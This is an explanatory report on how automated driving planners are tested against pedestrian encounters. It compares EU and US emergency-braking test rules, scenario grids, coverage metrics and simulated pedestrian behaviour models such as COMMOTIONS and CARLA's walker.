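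The US standard dates from May 2024. That November, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) corrected an error in the obstructed-pedestrian test, according to its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Developers should therefore work from the amended text. Most carmakers have to comply from September 2029, but in November 2026 the agency proposed moving this date to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

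Euro NCAP's 2026 update starts from its 2023 rating scenarios and adds "robustness layers", which change the test conditions, for example by adding street furniture that clutters the scene without fully hiding the pedestrian. A project by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues contributed proposals for these layers. Their paper, *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, explains that the 2026 tests change only one condition at a time, so they don't include a cluttered street at night with a second pedestrian nearby, which would change three. The EU regulation lets manufacturers use Euro NCAP's scenarios as guidance for showing that an ADS meets the crossing requirements.

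The EU and US rules differ most when something hides the person. In the US test, a child dummy walks out past two parked cars, and a car doing 50 km/h must not touch it. If the parked cars are as close to the car's path as the standard allows, a sensor at the centre of the car's front has a clear view of the middle of the dummy from about 23 m away. With hard braking the car needs 20.7 m, so it can just stop in time. Under the EU provision for obstructed pedestrians, an ADS that approached at 50 km/h and hit the child at 30 km/h would comply. The EU text doesn't fix where the person appears, so it also has to cover tighter cases than the US test. Still, a developer who used the EU minimum as a pass criterion would be holding an automated car to a lower standard than the US will require of an ordinary car's emergency brake.

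For someone waiting at the kerb, the most useful provision is an EU formula for how late a person can enter the lane with the ADS still obliged to avoid them. The obligation applies if the time to collision at that moment is above

TTC = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the car's speed, β its deceleration (6 m/s²), ρ the time before braking starts (0.1 s) and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 s). This is the usual stopping distance divided by the speed, with an allowance for the brakes building up. It gives 0.94 s at 30 km/h and 1.41 s at 50 km/h, or distances of about 8 m and just under 20 m. Testers can use these values to place cases on both sides of the limit. The requirement holds only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. At 5 km/h someone walks 1 m in that time, so the formula covers an adult standing in plain view a metre from the lane, but not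 a child who steps out from behind a van half a metre from it.

### What the official tests leave out

Official tests have to be repeatable, so they take place under tightly controlled conditions. The US standard calls for a dry road, no rain or fog, and nothing within 7.4 m of either side of the car's path except what the test itself requires. It allows daylight of at least 2,000 lux or darkness of at most 0.2 lux, which excludes dusk and most lit streets.

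The US tests also don't measure anticipation, such as whether a planner would have slowed down 50 m earlier, because the car holds its speed until the system warns or brakes. The US standard tests for needless braking with a steel plate on the road and a gap between two parked cars. Neither test includes a person who stays at the kerb, which is the most common reason a planner might brake needlessly in a city. The EU's on-road tests are better in this respect because they include pedestrian crossings with and without people approaching.

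In its *Letter on Using Realistic Pedestrian and Cyclist Velocities*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that a limit of 5 km/h leaves half the population unprotected while walking at their normal pace, and suggested using the 95th percentile of walking speed instead. "Unprotected" is a little strong, because when someone moves faster than the limit and a collision has become unavoidable, an ADS may switch from avoiding it to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. But the rule gives testers no firm pass criterion for pedestrians above the limit.

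The measurements support ETSC's choice of target. At a crossing in Stockholm, Petersson and colleagues found that pedestrians walked at a median of about 6 km/h when a car gave way to them and 5.5 km/h when they let the car go first. In reconstructed German crashes, pedestrians averaged about 7 km/h, with a wide spread. Such differences matter to a planner because, by the earlier formula for passing someone at the kerb, the car's maximum speed at 2 m of clearance drops from 47 to 27 km/h if the pedestrian steps out at 7 km/h instead of 5.

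ETSC had also complained that the tests in the draft EU regulation focused mainly on other vehicles. Four of the 14 entries in the adopted list of collision-avoidance tests involve a pedestrian.

### Crash records, recordings and hazard analysis

Crash records show which encounters hurt people. In Petersson and colleagues' data, straight crossings, in which neither the car nor the pedestrian turns, made up 52% of car-pedestrian crashes in Germany and 53% in a Swedish insurance database. Among fatal crashes, the shares were 63% and 68%. Something blocked the view in 41% of the German straight-crossing crashes. Other figures differed widely between the databases. For example, only 23% of the German straight-crossing crashes happened at a designated crossing, compared with 61% of the Swedish ones, so a test set based on one database would have the wrong mix of crossing locations for the other.

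The large databases also lack details relevant to automated driving. Petersson and colleagues therefore examined 140 crashes closely and found obstructed views in about half of them and street clutter, mostly posts, in nearly all. Among the crashes with stored images from the car's camera, about a fifth had another pedestrian or cyclist within 7 m of the person hit. The cases were picked for variety, so these proportions are not estimates for crashes in general, but they do show that crash scenes are rarely as empty as a test track.

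The main weakness of crash records is that they reflect human mistakes. A man standing at a crosswalk talking on his phone rarely causes a crash, because drivers can see what he's doing. An ADS may have much more trouble with him than a tired driver would.

Recordings of ordinary traffic fill some of that gap. At a Norwegian crossing, Petersson and colleagues found that people stepped onto the road well beyond the painted lines and at many angles, often taking a shortcut. At the Stockholm site, people sped up just before stepping into the road, unlike the dummies in typical tests. Recordings also give realistic speeds for normal driving, but these can mislead testers who use them for emergencies. Cars averaged 24 km/h shortly before the Norwegian crossing and 16 km/h shortly before the Stockholm one. In the German crashes, they averaged 37 km/h two seconds before hitting someone who came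 from the right and 44 km/h for someone from the left.

Public planning benchmarks label their recordings so that testers can collect similar scenes without watching hours of video. In nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, the pedestrian labels include "waiting for pedestrian to cross", "near pedestrian on crosswalk" and "near multiple pedestrians". But "waiting for pedestrian to cross" describes the recorded car's behaviour as well as the pedestrian's, so it leaves out scenes in which the driver should have yielded but drove on. Dangerous encounters are also rare in any recording of normal traffic.

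Hazard analysis can produce scenarios that nobody has recorded. The EU regulation suggests listing the objects in the ODD, what each might do, and then how the ADS should respond. An analyst can also take an ordinary crossing and ask what happens if each step comes early, late, twice or not at all. This quickly produces scenarios in which a person stops halfway, turns back, or looks ready to cross but doesn't. Under the regulation, the parameters for critical scenarios should cover reasonably foreseeable values, including values that no database contains.

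The results of an analysis depend on which scenarios the analysts think of, and they don't show how often each scenario occurs. The regulation's own example table lists pedestrians crossing inside a crosswalk, crossing outside one, and walking along the pavement. It also includes static animals and debris in the lane, but no pedestrian standing still. The regulation's track tests do include a stationary pedestrian, which is a good reason to check an analysis against another source.

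### One logical scenario and its 7,200 cases

Suppose a developer writes a logical scenario for a person crossing a two-lane street and chooses a few values for each factor:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Car speed | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 km/h | 5 |
| Walking speed | 3, 5, 7, 10 km/h | 4 |
| Start delay: how far the car is from the crossing line, in time, when the person sets off | 0.5 to 5.0 s in steps of 0.5 s | 10 |
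| Side | Right, left | 2 |
| Obstruction | None, parked car, parked van | 3 |
| Light | Day, dark | 2 |
| Body type | Adult, child, wheelchair user | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 7,200 concrete cases. At 20 s each, one computer running in real time would finish them in 40 hours. Adding three more factors with five values each, such as road grip, distance from the kerb and the gap to the car behind, raises the total to 900,000 cases, which would take the same computer 208 days. Developers use many computers, but each additional factor multiplies the work.

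Most of the 7,200 cases are also less demanding than they look. Suppose the car sweeps a strip 2.1 m wide, and the person starts 1 m from it on the right or 4.5 m from it on the left. If the car keeps its speed, its front hits the person in only 18 of the 80 combinations of side, walking speed and start delay. In the other 62, one of them reaches the crossing point well before the other. A planner that ignored pedestrians would therefore avoid a frontal collision in 5,580 of the 7,200 cases, or 78%. Those cases are useful for finding near misses and needless braking, but they shouldn't count towards a collision-avoidance score.

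The US standard avoids this problem by timing the dummy so that, without braking, the car would hit it at a chosen point on the car's front. A tester can do the same in simulation by setting that point of contact instead of the start delay. Every case is then a real conflict, and the tester can keep a separate set of encounters in which the car should drive on.

Some cases may be duplicates. If the planner receives a perfect object list, a run in the dark is identical to the same run by day, unless the tester makes pedestrians appear on the list later at night. Adding a parked van also makes no difference if the simulator draws the van but doesn't use it to hide anyone. Before reporting the number of cases, a developer should check that each factor can affect the planner's input or the car's motion.

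### Sampling and coverage

A tester can run a sample instead of every case. A random sample of 300 of the 900,000 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the planner fails in 1% of all cases, but only a 3% chance if it fails in 0.01% of them, or 90 cases. Random sampling can also leave parts of a range untested. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this by dividing each range into as many slices as there are runs and using every slice once.

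Neither method's pass rate predicts how the planner will perform on the road. The grid contains as many cases of a pedestrian running at 10 km/h as of one walking at 5 km/h, although walking is far more common. Testers can correct for this by weighting each case by how often it happens, if they know the frequencies.

Combinatorial coverage is based on the idea that many failures need only two or three particular conditions at once. A test set should therefore include every pair of values, such as a child and darkness, or a car at 60 km/h and a parked van. The 7,200-case scenario needs at least 50 runs for this, because car speed and start delay form 50 pairs and each run can include only one. The minimum is still 50 when the three extra factors raise the total to 900,000 cases, though a real set may need a few more. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 200 runs for the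 smaller scenario and 250 for the larger.

Covering every pair of parameter values is a weak standard for pedestrian encounters, however, because whether the car can avoid the person depends largely on car speed, walking speed and start delay together. These three parameters have 200 combinations, so 50 runs can include at most a quarter of them. If the runs are spread evenly, only about 11 will put the car on course to hit the pedestrian.

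A coverage metric is the share of a list that the tests have included, so the result depends on the list. The same 50 runs could cover 100% of the single values, 100% of the pairs, 25% of the combinations of speeds and delay, and 0.7% of the full grid. A developer who reports 100% coverage should therefore state which list was used. The EU regulation requires "sufficient test coverage" without specifying a percentage, although its model test report includes a review of minimum coverage thresholds.

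Complete coverage of the parameters, such as walking speed, would still not cover the ODD, because in all 900,000 cases someone crosses in front of a car driving straight ahead. In Petersson and colleagues' weighted German data, that situation accounts for about half of car-pedestrian crashes. Turning cars account for another 16% and reversing cars for 17%. The car also drives straight in the US pedestrian tests, and the one turning case in the EU's list of collision-avoidance tests involves a cyclist.

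No one has a complete list of what can happen in a city, so no one can calculate the exact percentage of an ODD that a test set covers. A developer can estimate how much is missing by counting the pedestrian encounters that fit none of the set's logical scenarios, using recordings that weren't used to build the set. If 30 out of 200 encounters don't fit, those 30 show where some of the gaps are.

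### A small test set in practice

Research papers often use far fewer cases. *Connecting the Dots* (van der Ploeg, Braat and colleagues, 2023) tested a planner that combines trajectory optimisation with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules about objects and their relations. These rules determine how much risk the planner assigns to the space around each object. An object counts as high-risk if there is more than a 5% chance that it is a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user and more than a 5% chance of a collision with it. Another rule makes it unacceptable to cross a dashed lane marking while someone is crossing the road, which discourages the car from swerving around them.

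The team ran 96 variations with a pedestrian crossing from the left and 96 with one crossing from the right. They varied the pedestrian's starting position, heading and speed, which ranged from 1 to 2.2 m/s (about 3.6 to 8 km/h). The car reached its destination without a collision in all 192 runs. It braked gently, stopped more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian, and drove on once the pedestrian had passed.

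This is reasonable evidence that the planner can handle a visible person crossing an otherwise simple road. The walking speeds extend well above the EU's 5 km/h, and the team used the same planner settings throughout instead of tuning them to each case. The runs also show that the car moves off again.

The tests show much less about harder scenarios. The planner received the positions of objects directly, without sensor errors, and predicted that everyone would keep their present speed and direction. This prediction works well for a person who walks steadily, but not for the people in Stockholm who sped up at the kerb. The car always started from a standstill at the same place and could reach at most 36 km/h, so the tests did not vary its approach speed separately. Predicting hidden road users was left to future work. No run in either set included a person who stayed standing at the kerb.

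In other tests from the same study, the planner succeeded in all nine variations with an obstacle in the lane and no other traffic. In 108 variations with an oncoming vehicle added, the car hit a cardboard box once and twice got stuck before reaching its destination. The failures appeared only when the planner had to deal with two things at once, which none of the 192 pedestrian runs required.

### Pedestrians that test sets often leave out

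Groups are probably the most important omission, since people often walk together. A planner may time the car to arrive just after the first person has left the lane, while a second is still in it. In the crossing encounter used earlier to compare pass criteria, the car reached the person's path 1.5 s after the person had left the strip the car would pass through. Someone following 2.5 m behind at the same pace would still have been in that strip.

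People also stop halfway across the road, perhaps because they've dropped something or have just noticed the car. The US dummy can't represent this, because it keeps moving until the run ends. A planner that slows just enough to pass behind a pedestrian needs to be tested with one who stops in its path. The scenario set has to include this case, although how the pedestrian decides to stop is part of the pedestrian model.

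The US test of a child near parked cars covers only a child who appears beyond the front of the row. Petersson and colleagues note that existing protocols leave out pedestrians who come out between vehicles, and vehicles that block the view on the opposite side of the road. The US standard also requires the parked cars to be at least 2.2 m from the centre of the test car's path. On a narrow street where that distance is 1.5 m, a child walking out at 5 km/h comes into view about 16 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, which is too late to stop. To stop in time, the car would have to be doing no more than about 34 km/h.

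A wheelchair user is shorter than a standing adult, so a parked car that leaves a standing adult's head visible may hide a wheelchair user completely. Wheelchair users can also keep rolling after they stop pushing. The US standard uses only a standing adult and a child. A simulator that gives every pedestrian the same body and acceleration will miss these differences, even if one pedestrian looks like a wheelchair user.

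When someone is directing traffic, the planner's correct response depends on their gesture. The EU's on-road tests include a stop ordered by an officer, but a road worker may wave the car on, and the planner then has to pass a person standing in the road. These two cases look the same in an object list that contains only position, speed and size, so the tester has to add the gesture to the planner's input.

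A person lying on the road may be the rarest of these cases and one of the worst to get wrong. The EU's list of obstacles includes a fallen bicycle and a dustbin but not a fallen person. The EU also has a test in which the ADS must not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a small branch. This test helps prevent needless braking, but a developer who tunes the system to pass it should also run the scene with a person on the ground, including one only partly in the lane.

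## Modelling how the simulated pedestrian behaves

A concrete scenario fixes where a person starts and when they set off. The simulator also needs a model of what that person does as the car slows, stops or keeps coming, and this model can change the results even when the planner stays the same. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested one planner with the surrounding cars controlled in several ways. The planner's collision rate was 1.45% when those cars used the team's own learned model, 2.33% when they followed a simple car-following rule, and 8.92% when they used a learned model that did not update its plans as the scene changed. Pedestrians are harder to model than cars because they have no lane to follow and can turn round.

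### Scripts and recordings

The simplest simulated pedestrian follows a path the tester scripted in advance, usually setting off when the car comes within a chosen distance or time. Scripts are repeatable and can guarantee a conflict, so they are good for testing whether a planner brakes in time, but they show little about how the planner's driving affects what people do. When Li and colleagues compared pedestrian models, their scripted pedestrian never stepped out earlier because the car was yielding, and it set off even when the car was on a parallel road. A planner that creeps towards a crosswalk can pass a scripted test and still confuse a real person.

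A replayed pedestrian repeats the movements of a real person who was responding to a different car. Suppose the recorded driver passed a woman at the kerb after 4 s, and she stepped out behind the car at 5 s. A more cautious planner slows down and reaches the crosswalk at 6 s. The replayed woman still steps out at 5 s, into the path of a car that a real person would have seen coming, so a collision with her would be a false failure.

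Replay can also produce a false pass. If the recorded woman stayed at the kerb because the driver didn't slow, she still stays there when the tested car slows to walking pace, even though a real person might take that as an invitation to cross.

Even in the nuPlan benchmark's "reactive" mode, only the vehicles react. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements because, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

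Replay can still be reasonable, though. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive road users for training but replays all road users in its tests, so that errors in the simulated traffic don't get mixed up with errors in the tested model. Replay also makes the test reproducible. It works while the tested car stays close to the recording.

### Walkers that follow rules

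A rule-based pedestrian chooses its movement afresh at each time step. In a social-force model, the choice is a sum of pushes and pulls:

acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity) / τ + repulsion from nearby people and objects

Here τ is roughly the time a person takes to correct their speed. Someone who is standing still, wants to walk at 1.4 m/s and has a τ of 0.5 s starts with an acceleration of 2.8 m/s². In the simplest version, repulsion depends only on distance, so a parked car 5 m away repels a pedestrian as strongly as a car at the same distance approaching at 50 km/h. That is tolerable in a crowd, where everyone moves slowly, but someone crossing a road has to judge when the car will arrive.

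Li and colleagues changed how the tested car drove and recorded how each kind of simulated pedestrian responded. Social-force pedestrians reacted to 20% of the changes and collided with the car in 22.5% of cases. With a standard collision-avoidance method added, they reacted to 45% of the changes and collided in 10% of cases. A tester who attributed those collisions to the planner would often be wrong, because the simulated pedestrian had failed to react to the car.

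CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, has a built-in walker that also follows simple rules. The tester gives it a destination and a maximum speed, and it follows a walkable route with basic avoidance of anything nearby. The walker has no model of the decision to cross and doesn't predict where vehicles will go, as Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*.

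Rule-based simulation can also inflate the score of a planner that uses the same rules. In nuPlan's reactive mode, a planner based on a car-following rule scored higher than the learned planners, but the surrounding cars used a similar rule, and the benchmark's developers warn that this may have given the planner an unfair advantage. The same could happen with pedestrians if a planner predicts their movement with the same social-force model that the simulator uses to move them. *Pedestrian-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Complex Urban Scenarios* (Moller, Nyberg and colleagues, 2025) reports safe and efficient driving through crowds of social-force pedestrians in a 2D simulator, and states that the planner still needs testing in a complete software stack on real cars.

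### Pedestrians that learn

Developers can instead train a neural network on recorded traffic and let it control the simulated road users. Their movements then look natural, at least in situations that the recordings contain. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *TerraZero* that such models are no better than their recordings, which include few dangerous encounters, and that most of the models react little or not at all to the tested car. A planner could therefore pass a test because the simulated road users did not respond to its mistakes.

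Standard scores may not reveal this. Open-loop error can mislead here, as it can with planners. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports mounting evidence that it correlates poorly with quality in closed-loop simulation. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) argues that Waymo's public benchmark for simulated road users mainly scores realism and doesn't adequately test how they respond to a car that departs from its recorded trajectory.

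Wu and colleagues instead use self-play, in which simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians learn by trial and error among copies of themselves, without human examples. These road users do react, but the training rewards them for reaching their goals safely, and people don't always cross in the way that best achieves this. A planner that does well among these competent pedestrians might still do badly among distracted ones.

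Li and colleagues combine a simple formula with recorded data. In their model, a person near the kerb steps out within a short time Δt with probability 1 − exp(−λΔt). The rate λ depends on the gap to the nearest threatening car, whether that car is yielding, how long the person has waited, and a few other factors. If λ stays at 0.5 per second, the person has a 39% chance of stepping out within one second.

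The team estimated most of the factors from recorded crossings, but the recordings contained too few yielding cars, so they set the effect of yielding themselves. The simulated pedestrians stepped out earlier in 92% of cases where the car yielded. This confirms that the model works as intended, but it is not independent evidence of how people respond to yielding.

### Pedestrians designed to cause collisions

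Adversarial pedestrians are designed to make the planner fail. Wang and colleagues cite a "suicidal pedestrian" trained to collide with the car, and a jaywalker model that can dash out, freeze in the middle of the road or run back. These pedestrians find failures quickly, but some of those failures occur only when the pedestrian behaves in a way no real person would. Fixing them all may produce a car that brakes for every pedestrian.

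Some of the failures also occur outside the simulator, however. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recreated, on a closed road, a generated scenario in which a pedestrian suddenly emerges from behind an obstruction. The test vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of 15 runs, even though the team had made the scenario easier, for example by limiting the car's speed. The result doesn't measure how often people step out like that.

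### How people decide whether to cross

Someone at the kerb has to judge whether there is time to cross before the next car arrives. Researchers call the choice gap acceptance, and the probability of accepting rises with the length of the gap. Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, use the formula

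p = 1 / (1 + e^−1.2(g − 5))

where g is the gap in seconds. It gives 8% for a gap of 3 s, 50% for 5 s and 92% for 7 s. The team chose the constants to approximate the results of earlier studies, so they are no more than typical values.

Waiting makes people accept shorter gaps. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* reviews studies in which people were more willing to cross in front of a faster car when the time gap was the same, probably because the faster car is farther away. A 4 s gap is 33 m at 30 km/h but 56 m at 50 km/h.

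Gap length alone cannot explain why people cross in front of a car that is giving way. While a car brakes to a stop exactly at the crossing line, the gap keeps shrinking until the car stands still. Amann and colleagues therefore add a second formula, based on how fast the gap is changing:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−1.7(r − 0.5)), with r = b × d / v² − 1

Here r is the rate of change of the gap, b the car's deceleration, d its distance from the crossing line and v its speed. At constant speed r is −1 and the formula gives 7%. If two cars travelling at 10 m/s start braking 40 m from the line, the one braking at 1.25 m/s² stops at the line and the one braking at 1.67 m/s² stops 10 m short of it.

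| Speed while braking | Car that stops at the line | Car that stops 10 m short |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | Gap 4.0 s, acceptance 15% | Gap 4.0 s, acceptance 20% |
| 5 m/s | Gap 2.0 s, acceptance 15% | Gap 3.5 s, acceptance 36% |
| 2 m/s | Gap 0.8 s, acceptance 15% | Gap 5.6 s, acceptance over 99% |

Both cars are yielding, but only one makes it obvious. The full model blends the two formulas and has the pedestrian decide repeatedly whether to cross, so small probabilities add up. With a 15% chance at each decision, the pedestrian has about a 56% chance of setting off within five decisions. This helps explain why people often start crossing before a yielding car has stopped. When a planner brakes therefore affects when the pedestrian moves as well as where the car stops.

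*Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues, 2020) studied how 30 people, walking on a treadmill in virtual reality, decided whether to cross in front of automated cars. The participants rejected 1,195 of the 1,703 recorded gaps in traffic. The team used the data to build a model of a pedestrian who approaches, waits, crosses or walks away. The simulated pedestrian decides whether to cross at the start of each gap and keeps to that decision. The model can therefore predict who will wait for a bigger gap, but not who will change their mind when the car brakes.

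Real pedestrians change their minds. They hesitate, slowing down before they step out, and they abort crossings, retreating to the kerb after a step or two because the gap looks too short. Both behaviours are hard for a planner to handle, because a pedestrian who hesitates may seem to be giving way, and one who aborts may set off again.

### A pedestrian built from psychology

Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, investigated which mental processes a model must include to reproduce this behaviour. Their model, COMMOTIONS, combines several established theories. The simulated person sees the car's position imprecisely, estimates what its driver intends, weighs the future benefits and drawbacks of each action, and acts only once enough evidence has built up in favour of a change.

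Imprecise vision explained hesitation. Suppose a person thinks a car will arrive in 4 s but could be wrong by a second either way. They gain little if it arrives in 5 s, but could be hit if it arrives in 3 s. Averaging over both possibilities makes crossing at full pace look worse than it would with perfect vision, so the person slows down to make sure it is safe.

The team tried to reproduce five known behaviours of pedestrians and drivers, including hesitation and early crossing in front of a yielding car. Only the version of the model that included all the main theories reproduced all five. The team narrowed down the versions using data from 60 people who made crossing decisions in virtual reality, then tested the chosen one in a separate experiment with 1,280 encounters between 32 pairs of people, one driving and one walking. The model predicted well how often the pedestrian would go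 first, which is better evidence than a fit to known data. However, before making its predictions, the team removed some versions in which the simulated person got stuck at a standstill.

### The same crossing with two kinds of pedestrian

Wang and colleagues, including Markkula, put COMMOTIONS pedestrians into CARLA and compared them with its built-in walker. They tested each kind of pedestrian with CARLA's own car controller, which follows the lane and brakes at preset thresholds, and with Autoware, a complete open-source ADS.

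The car drove at 30 km/h towards a zebra crossing without traffic lights. The pedestrian started 2 m back from the kerb when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 s away (50 to 150 m). Each combination of pedestrian, controller and arrival time had 20 runs, 320 in total. For COMMOTIONS, the 20 runs were four for each of five simulated individuals, because the individuals differ from one another and each also varies from run to run.

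All the collisions involved CARLA's walker, most often when the car started 10 or 14 s away. The COMMOTIONS pedestrians crossed ahead of the car in about 10% of runs when it started 6 s away and in nearly all runs at 18 s. CARLA's walker showed no clear trend with arrival time and, with CARLA's controller, often crossed first even at 6 s. With that walker and controller, the car braked harder than 2.5 m/s² in more than 80% of the 6 s runs. With COMMOTIONS pedestrians, it braked that hard in fewer than 20% of runs at every arrival time.

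The rising share of people who cross first is the best evidence of realism here, because real pedestrians show the same trend. The exact percentages are harder to compare, since participants in most earlier studies made their decision at the kerb. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence, because even 160 independent runs without one would be compatible with a true collision rate of almost 2%, and these runs weren't independent, since they repeated the same individuals. CARLA's walker also had to start from the nearest point on the simulator's walking network, so the two kinds of pedestrian didn't always start from the same place.

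### Finding risky individuals and tuning the brakes

Wang and colleagues then looked for encounters that were dangerous but plausible. They created 100 COMMOTIONS individuals and searched for the arrival time between 6 and 18 s that gave each one the shortest post-encroachment time (PET). This stage used only CARLA's controller because the search needed many automated runs.

Eight of the 100 individuals had a PET below 1.5 s, typically when the car started 6 to 10 s away, and even they were not in danger in every run. A tester who simulated one average pedestrian, or ran each individual once, could easily have missed them. The search kept each individual's worst result from dozens of runs, so the count of eight can't be used to estimate how many real people would be at risk.

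The team used these cases to tune the controller's braking distance, the distance at which it starts an emergency stop. They tried settings from 4 to 25 m. From 30 km/h, a stop at the study's comfort limit of 2.5 m/s² takes about 14 m, so a very short setting forces hard braking. A setting was acceptable only if every case in the tuning set kept a PET of at least 1.5 s and stayed within the comfort limit. Among the acceptable settings, the team chose the one that delayed the car least.

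They tuned the controller separately on the risky cases, on an equal number of random COMMOTIONS cases, and on an equal number with the adversarial jaywalker. They then scored every version on the same 100 COMMOTIONS individuals, each at their riskiest arrival time:

| Tuned on | Mean PET | Minimum PET | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
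| Risky COMMOTIONS cases | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random COMMOTIONS cases | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker cases | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

The version tuned on random cases had the smoothest drives but let one encounter fall to 1.23 s, while the version tuned on risky cases stayed above the 1.5 s limit. The jaywalker version also stayed above the limit, but it lost five times as much time and braked hard more than twice as often. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the jaywalker's exaggerated behaviour, which pushed the search towards a much longer braking distance.

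The scoring favours COMMOTIONS, however. The 100 scoring cases include the eight risky ones used for tuning, so the controller had already been tuned on the hardest cases. None of the 100 involves a jaywalker. The comparison therefore shows the drawbacks of extra caution when people behave like COMMOTIONS pedestrians, but not its benefits when someone freezes in the road. A fairer test would score every version on new cases from both models. The difference between minimum PETs of 1.62 and 1.80 s is also weak evidence, because each figure comes from a single worst run and the pedestrians vary from run to run.

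Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. It involved one car, one pedestrian and one crossing, and they adjusted a single setting of a basic controller that doesn't actively yield. They note that the pedestrian model leaves out groups, eye contact and cultural norms, and that running it at scale takes considerable computing power.

### A pedestrian that learns with human limits

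The September 2026 study *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* simulates a pedestrian who learns by trial and error and has human limitations. The pedestrian notices only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 m away, and judges their distance imprecisely. Every 0.3 s, the pedestrian chooses to stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. A change of movement takes another 0.35 s on average to begin, and a car at 50 km/h travels 9 m in the combined 0.65 s.

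The simulated pedestrian learned to cross in CARLA traffic, with rewards for crossing and penalties for collisions, close calls, delay and effort. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side, loses 120 for a collision and loses 0.2 for each second that passes. A collision instead of a successful crossing therefore lowers the score by 160 points, and a 10 s wait lowers it by 2. Leaving aside the discount that training applies to later rewards, the simulated pedestrian should accept one extra collision in 80 crossings to save 10 s on each, a risk few real people would knowingly take.

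The study checks for ten behaviours that researchers have observed in real pedestrians:

- before crossing, hesitation, growing impatience, more crossings when the time gap is longer, more crossings in front of faster cars with the same time gap, and earlier crossings when a yielding car approaches slowly or stops farther away;
- during the crossing, retreats to the kerb, and running or stepping back from danger;
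- on wider roads, crossing in one go when traffic is light and lane by lane when it is heavy.

The model reproduced the general pattern of all ten behaviours, although the evidence varies in strength. Hesitation rose steeply with traffic density, while running increased only slightly, and that increase was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The two strategies for wider roads are opposites, so a rise in one is automatically a fall in the other, and they count as a single finding. For most behaviours, the team compared only the direction of the effect with human studies, not its size. Still, the model can test a planner against a pedestrian who steps out, retreats and tries again, which tests with scripted pedestrians do not do.

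### Fewer collisions can mean an easier test

The new model's pedestrians collided with a vehicle in 7.5% of 10,000 crossing attempts, compared with 23.3% of 2,000 attempts for CARLA's walker. Both faced CARLA's ordinary traffic, which the team had set not to yield to pedestrians, with no ADS under test. The figures therefore measure how well the pedestrians avoided vehicles that wouldn't yield.

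A lower collision rate is more realistic in one sense, since real people rarely walk into traffic and, according to the study, 7.5% is still above real-world rates. But the collision rate alone isn't enough to tell good human judgement from excessive caution. A simulated pedestrian who never left the kerb would have no collisions and would be useless for testing. In the study, 10.2% of attempts ended without a crossing.

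A simulated pedestrian who is good at escaping can also hide the planner's mistakes. Suppose a pedestrian is 1 m into the car's path when they notice that it is braking too late. After 0.65 s they start stepping back at 2 m/s, and half a second later they are clear. If the car reaches their original position 1.2 s after they noticed it, the simulator records no collision and the planner passes, although it was the pedestrian who avoided the collision. Testers can catch this by recording every time the pedestrian runs, retreats or stops because of the car, then repeating those tests with a pedestrian who keeps walking.

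A pedestrian model's realism needs evidence beyond its collision rate, such as a comparison of simulated and real pedestrians on the gaps they accept, how long they hesitate, and when they respond to braking. The rising share of COMMOTIONS pedestrians who crossed first is evidence of this kind. Fewer collisions are probably a result of realism if the model also matches people on these measures. The test may have become easier if only the collision rate improves.

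### Realistic or difficult

Researchers disagree about how much realism testers should give up for difficulty. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) treats the two as inherently in conflict and argues for generators that let testers choose the balance. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, want simulated road users to avoid unintended collisions because such collisions make test results harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues argue that exaggerated behaviour leads developers to build overcautious cars.

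The choice of pedestrian model depends largely on what the tester wants to claim. To estimate how often a planner causes near misses or brakes needlessly, the simulated people need to behave like the real population. An adversarial pedestrian can't provide that estimate, however many failures it finds. But one failure is enough to show that a planner has a particular weakness, if a person could physically make the movement and the car had time to respond. The closed-road test with the hidden pedestrian is an example. Developers can then use a human-like model to judge how urgent the repair is.

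One weakness of that judgement is that "human-like" often means like a healthy young adult. The 60 people in Markkula and colleagues' crossing experiment were 19 to 36 years old, and the average age in Jayaraman and colleagues' study was 22.5. By that standard, a seven-year-old who runs after a ball or an older person who freezes halfway across may look unrealistic. Before discarding a dangerous case as implausible, a tester should check whether the model covers the kind of person involved.

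Both 2026 studies also omit people who aren't trying to cross, since every simulated pedestrian has a destination on the other side of the road. A script works well for simulating someone who would stay at the kerb whatever the car did.

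## Running the tests, searching for failures and estimating their rate

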